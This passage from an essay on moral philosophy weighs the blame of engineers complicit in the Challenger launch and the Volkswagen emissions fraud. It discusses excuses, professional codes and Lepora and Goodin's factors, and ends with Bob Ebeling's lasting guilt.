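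The excuse also assumes that other people will behave badly, which partly depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose that five engineers are able to do a piece of work, that the company asks them in turn, and that each independently refuses with probability r. The chance that all five refuse is

r⁵

If r is 0.2, an engineer's refusal has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of stopping the work. If r is 0.9, the chance is 59%. Each engineer who agrees to do the work therefore strengthens the others' excuse that refusing would achieve nothing. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) that when an engineer and his colleagues follow the same professional code, he can resist his employer without simply losing the job to someone less scrupulous.

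### "I would have lost my job"

Someone who says "I had no choice" usually means he disliked all his choices. Dennis Thompson compares him to the sea captain in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain still chooses how to respond to a storm he can't control. We should judge an employee the same way, by the alternatives he actually had.

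A threat can reduce blame without removing it entirely. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin discuss Sam, who makes Jim kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because he acts freely and Jim does not. In the summary of their book, a bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint is complicit but not blameworthy. The summary also gives the example of an engineer who helps build an oppressive system because her employer has threatened to dismiss her. She is complicit too, and probably still partly to blame, because dismissal is a less serious threat than death.

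The threat of dismissal should excuse an employee more when he has a lot to lose, and less when the work could seriously harm other people. A parent with no savings could reasonably keep quiet about a padded invoice, but not certify a part that he knew might kill someone. Liang had a large salary and decades of experience, so he could have left more easily than most people, although he had moved his family to California for the job.

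Fear of losing his job becomes a weaker excuse the longer an employee stays on the project. If he has to decide in a meeting, he may be unable to think of anything but his salary. If the work continues for years, he has time to look for another job, save some money or get legal advice. On the present evidence, Lund cannot use this excuse at all, since nobody testified that his job was at risk.

### "I did it for the company"

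The business ethicist Ronald Duska argued in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (1985) that nobody owes loyalty to a company. He thought loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward, as friends and families do. In his view, a company employs people to make a profit and keeps them only while they help it do so. An employee who makes sacrifices for it has mistaken a business arrangement for a friendship, and the company can exploit that mistake. Duska also rejected comparing a company to a sports team, because a game mainly affects people who have agreed to play, while a business affects everyone.

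Robert Larmer criticised this in 1992, in an article with the same title. He argued that a person can be loyal to someone who is not loyal in return, so a company's indifference doesn't make loyalty to it impossible. He also thought that being loyal means acting in someone's best interests, which may differ from what that person wants. Wrongdoing is not in an employer's best interests, so an employee who exposes it can be acting loyally.

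Larmer's view is attractive, but it reconciles loyalty with reporting wrongdoing too easily. An employee who reports a fraud may bankrupt the company and put thousands of people out of work, and it would be strange to tell them that he did it for their employer's good. Duska's argument also has a gap, because even if a company cannot deserve loyalty, colleagues can, and the earlier research suggests that many employees care more about their team than about the company.

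Neither view does much to excuse Liang. If Duska is right, Liang owed Volkswagen honest work for his pay and nothing more. If Larmer is right, a loyal engineer would have tried to stop the fraud in 2006, when stopping it would still have cost the company little. Roger Boisjoly came close to Larmer's ideal when he warned Thiokol that it could lose the motor contract because of the seals.

An unselfish motive might still make someone less blameworthy. We tend to think better of a man who steals medicine for his neighbour than of one who steals it to sell. Unlike a greedy engineer, a loyal one has at least risked something of his own for other people. But he has shown no more concern for the people who breathe the exhaust than the greedy engineer has. If we blame people mainly for how little they care about their victims, the two deserve about the same blame.

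On Lepora and Goodin's account, loyalty can even make a participant more blameworthy. A frightened engineer who hates the fraud does not share its purpose, so S, the term for shared purpose, is zero for him. A devoted engineer may adopt the plan as his own. Wanting Volkswagen to sell more cars is harmless, so he shares the wrongful purpose only if he also wants the company to deceive the regulators. But someone who worked on the deception for years can't easily claim that he wanted only the sales.

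Sometimes the people a loyal participant wants to help are in real need. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont scientist who altered research data. Poehlman told a court that this had come to seem right to him because his laboratory staff depended on grants for their salaries. Saving colleagues' jobs is a good aim, and sometimes it might justify a small wrong. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil, but they insist that it is still an evil, even when the intentions are pure. Poehlman's explanation also leaves out the researchers and patients who might have relied on his false data.

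### What engineers owe the public

Engineers have a duty that most other employees do not. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and makes faithfulness to their employers a lesser duty. If their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property, they must tell their employer and any other appropriate authority. In 2002 the Association of German Engineers adopted principles that likewise put public welfare ahead of private interests.

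Most American aerospace engineers don't need a licence, so the code was not a condition of working at Thiokol. Its defenders would say it still describes what the public can expect of anyone who calls himself an engineer. By that standard, Lund should not have taken off his engineering hat, because the safety of the seals was an engineering question whatever his job title. Boisjoly believed that engineers should give their advice and then leave the decision to management, but the code requires more when lives are at stake. To meet it, he might have had to telephone someone at NASA who did not know about the dispute, late at night and without figures to support his concern.

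In *Explaining Wrongdoing* (1989), Michael Davis uses what he calls microscopic vision to explain why a trained engineer might fail to see this. Training teaches professionals to notice details that other people miss. A shoemaker, for example, can tell at a glance how someone made a shoe. But concentrating on those details can keep professionals from noticing other things, just as a person looking into a microscope cannot see the rest of the room. Engineers learn to concentrate on whether a design is safe and works, and managers on schedules, costs and customers. Either group can overlook what the other finds obvious without being stupid or wicked.

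This may be what happened to Lund when Mason asked him to think like a manager. He may have begun to weigh the risk from the seals against other considerations, whereas an engineer would have treated it as a reason to stop. At Volkswagen, someone who had spent months making the software recognise a test more reliably could have seen only the technical problem.

Microscopic vision is a weaker excuse than ignorance, because people can choose to look beyond their narrow focus. Lund had argued against the launch earlier that evening, so he knew how an engineer would view it. If Davis is right, though, some of the responsibility belongs to those who train professionals and those who decide who may overrule them.

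### Four participants compared

We can see how Lepora and Goodin's factors work by comparing Lund, Boisjoly and Liang with an imaginary junior programmer at Volkswagen. She writes a small piece of code that checks a car's speed against a stored pattern. She suspects it will help Volkswagen cheat on emissions tests but doesn't ask.

| Person | Knowledge | Freedom to refuse | Contribution | Shared wrongful purpose |
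|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lund | Heard the whole warning; may have stopped believing it | High | Large: reversed the recommendation that could have stopped the launch | No sign of it |
| Boisjoly | Understood the danger better than almost anyone | Free to speak, at some cost | Very small: silent when asked for objections | No; opposed the launch |
| Liang | Knew what the device was for | Fairly high; had a large salary and years to leave | Large: calibrated the device and helped to mislead regulators | Yes; joined the plan |
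| Programmer | Suspected, but did not ask | Lower; new to the job | Small and easily replaced | No |

Invented numbers make the differences clearer. Let B be 10 for both cases, and let R and C run from 0 to 1. If Liang has R = 0.9, C = 0.6 and S = 2, his blame is 0.9 × (6 + 2) = 7.2. If the programmer has R = 0.4, C = 0.1 and S = 0, her blame is 0.4 × (1 + 0) = 0.4. If Boisjoly has R = 0.8, C = 0.05 and S = 0, his blame is also 0.8 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.4. He understood far more than the programmer but contributed less.

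Lund's blame is the hardest to estimate. With C = 0.9 and S = 0, it is nine times R. If he had sincerely changed his mind about the seals, and with fairly good reason, R might be 0.2 and his blame 1.8. If he still thought the engineers were probably right, R might be 0.8 and his blame 7.2, the same as Liang's. The calculation therefore depends most on whether he made a mistake or did something much worse, which is what Vaughan and her critics disagree about.

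One weakness of the formula is that it adds S without multiplying it by B, so sharing the purpose of a petty fraud could count as much as sharing the purpose of a massacre, unless we adjust S ourselves. Another is that it applies only to accomplices. Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and Lepora and Goodin would probably class him as a co-principal, which they generally consider worse than being an accomplice. Lund was a co-principal in Thiokol's recommendation but only a contributor to NASA's launch.

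Liang is blameworthy under almost every theory, because he knew about the cheating, had alternatives, contributed a great deal and intended to take part. Only Rosen's theory gives us reason to hesitate, since we cannot know what Liang was thinking, but by pleading guilty he admitted that he knew about the deception. Boisjoly deserves little or no blame under most theories. Kutz might say that Boisjoly belonged to the group that built the boosters, but Boisjoly did not intend to take part in the launch, which he had spent the evening opposing.

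Rosen, FitzPatrick, Kutz and Pauer-Studer disagree most about the programmer. Rosen would blame her only if she knew that she ought to ask and chose not to. FitzPatrick would blame her if we could reasonably have expected her to ask, which depends on how strong her suspicion was and how her department treated questions. Kutz would ask whether she intended to contribute to what the team was doing, and Pauer-Studer whether "I only write code" still makes sense as a description of her job. She could not defend herself by saying that nobody had confirmed her suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Rosen's example of a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist known for selling sugar in its place. The man has too little evidence to know that it is arsenic, but he is just as much to blame as if he had known.

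If she had asked and her supervisor had lied convincingly, nearly all these philosophers would excuse her. The supervisor would then be to blame for her work as well as his own.

### Ebeling's guilt

Bob Ebeling, who wrote the "HELP!" report, did more than most people to prevent the Challenger launch. The night before the launch, he told his wife the shuttle would blow up. He retired soon after the accident, suffering from depression. Thirty years later, in January 2016, he told National Public Radio that he should have done more and that God had made a mistake in choosing him for the job.

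By most of the standards above, Ebeling was wrong to blame himself. He knew of the danger and spoke up, and he had no vote. He could have objected again at the end of the call, or gone to someone outside the company, but this was a small failure compared with those of the people who overruled him. Rosen would say that guilt is the wrong feeling for someone in Ebeling's position. Rosen uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's term "agent regret" for what a driver feels after injuring a pedestrian through no fault of his own. The driver rightly feels worse than a bystander would, but he has nothing to be forgiven for.

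Kutz's work suggests a different way of understanding Ebeling's guilt. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a discussion of his book, argues that the men who bombed Dresden owed their victims regret, remembrance and self-examination, even though no one man's part had made a difference. We would think less of a crewman who said he didn't care what had happened. Ebeling had managed the final assembly of the motor that failed, so he was connected to the seven deaths as a stranger was not, and it would have been odd if he had felt nothing. But he could have regretted and remembered the deaths without believing for thirty years that he was a bad person.

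Hundreds of listeners wrote to Ebeling after the broadcast. Allan McDonald, who had also argued against the launch, told him he was not a loser, because he had tried to do something. Robert Lund and NASA's George Hardy, who had both backed the launch, told him Challenger was not his burden to bear. Ebeling said the letters had eased his mind. He died that March, aged 89.
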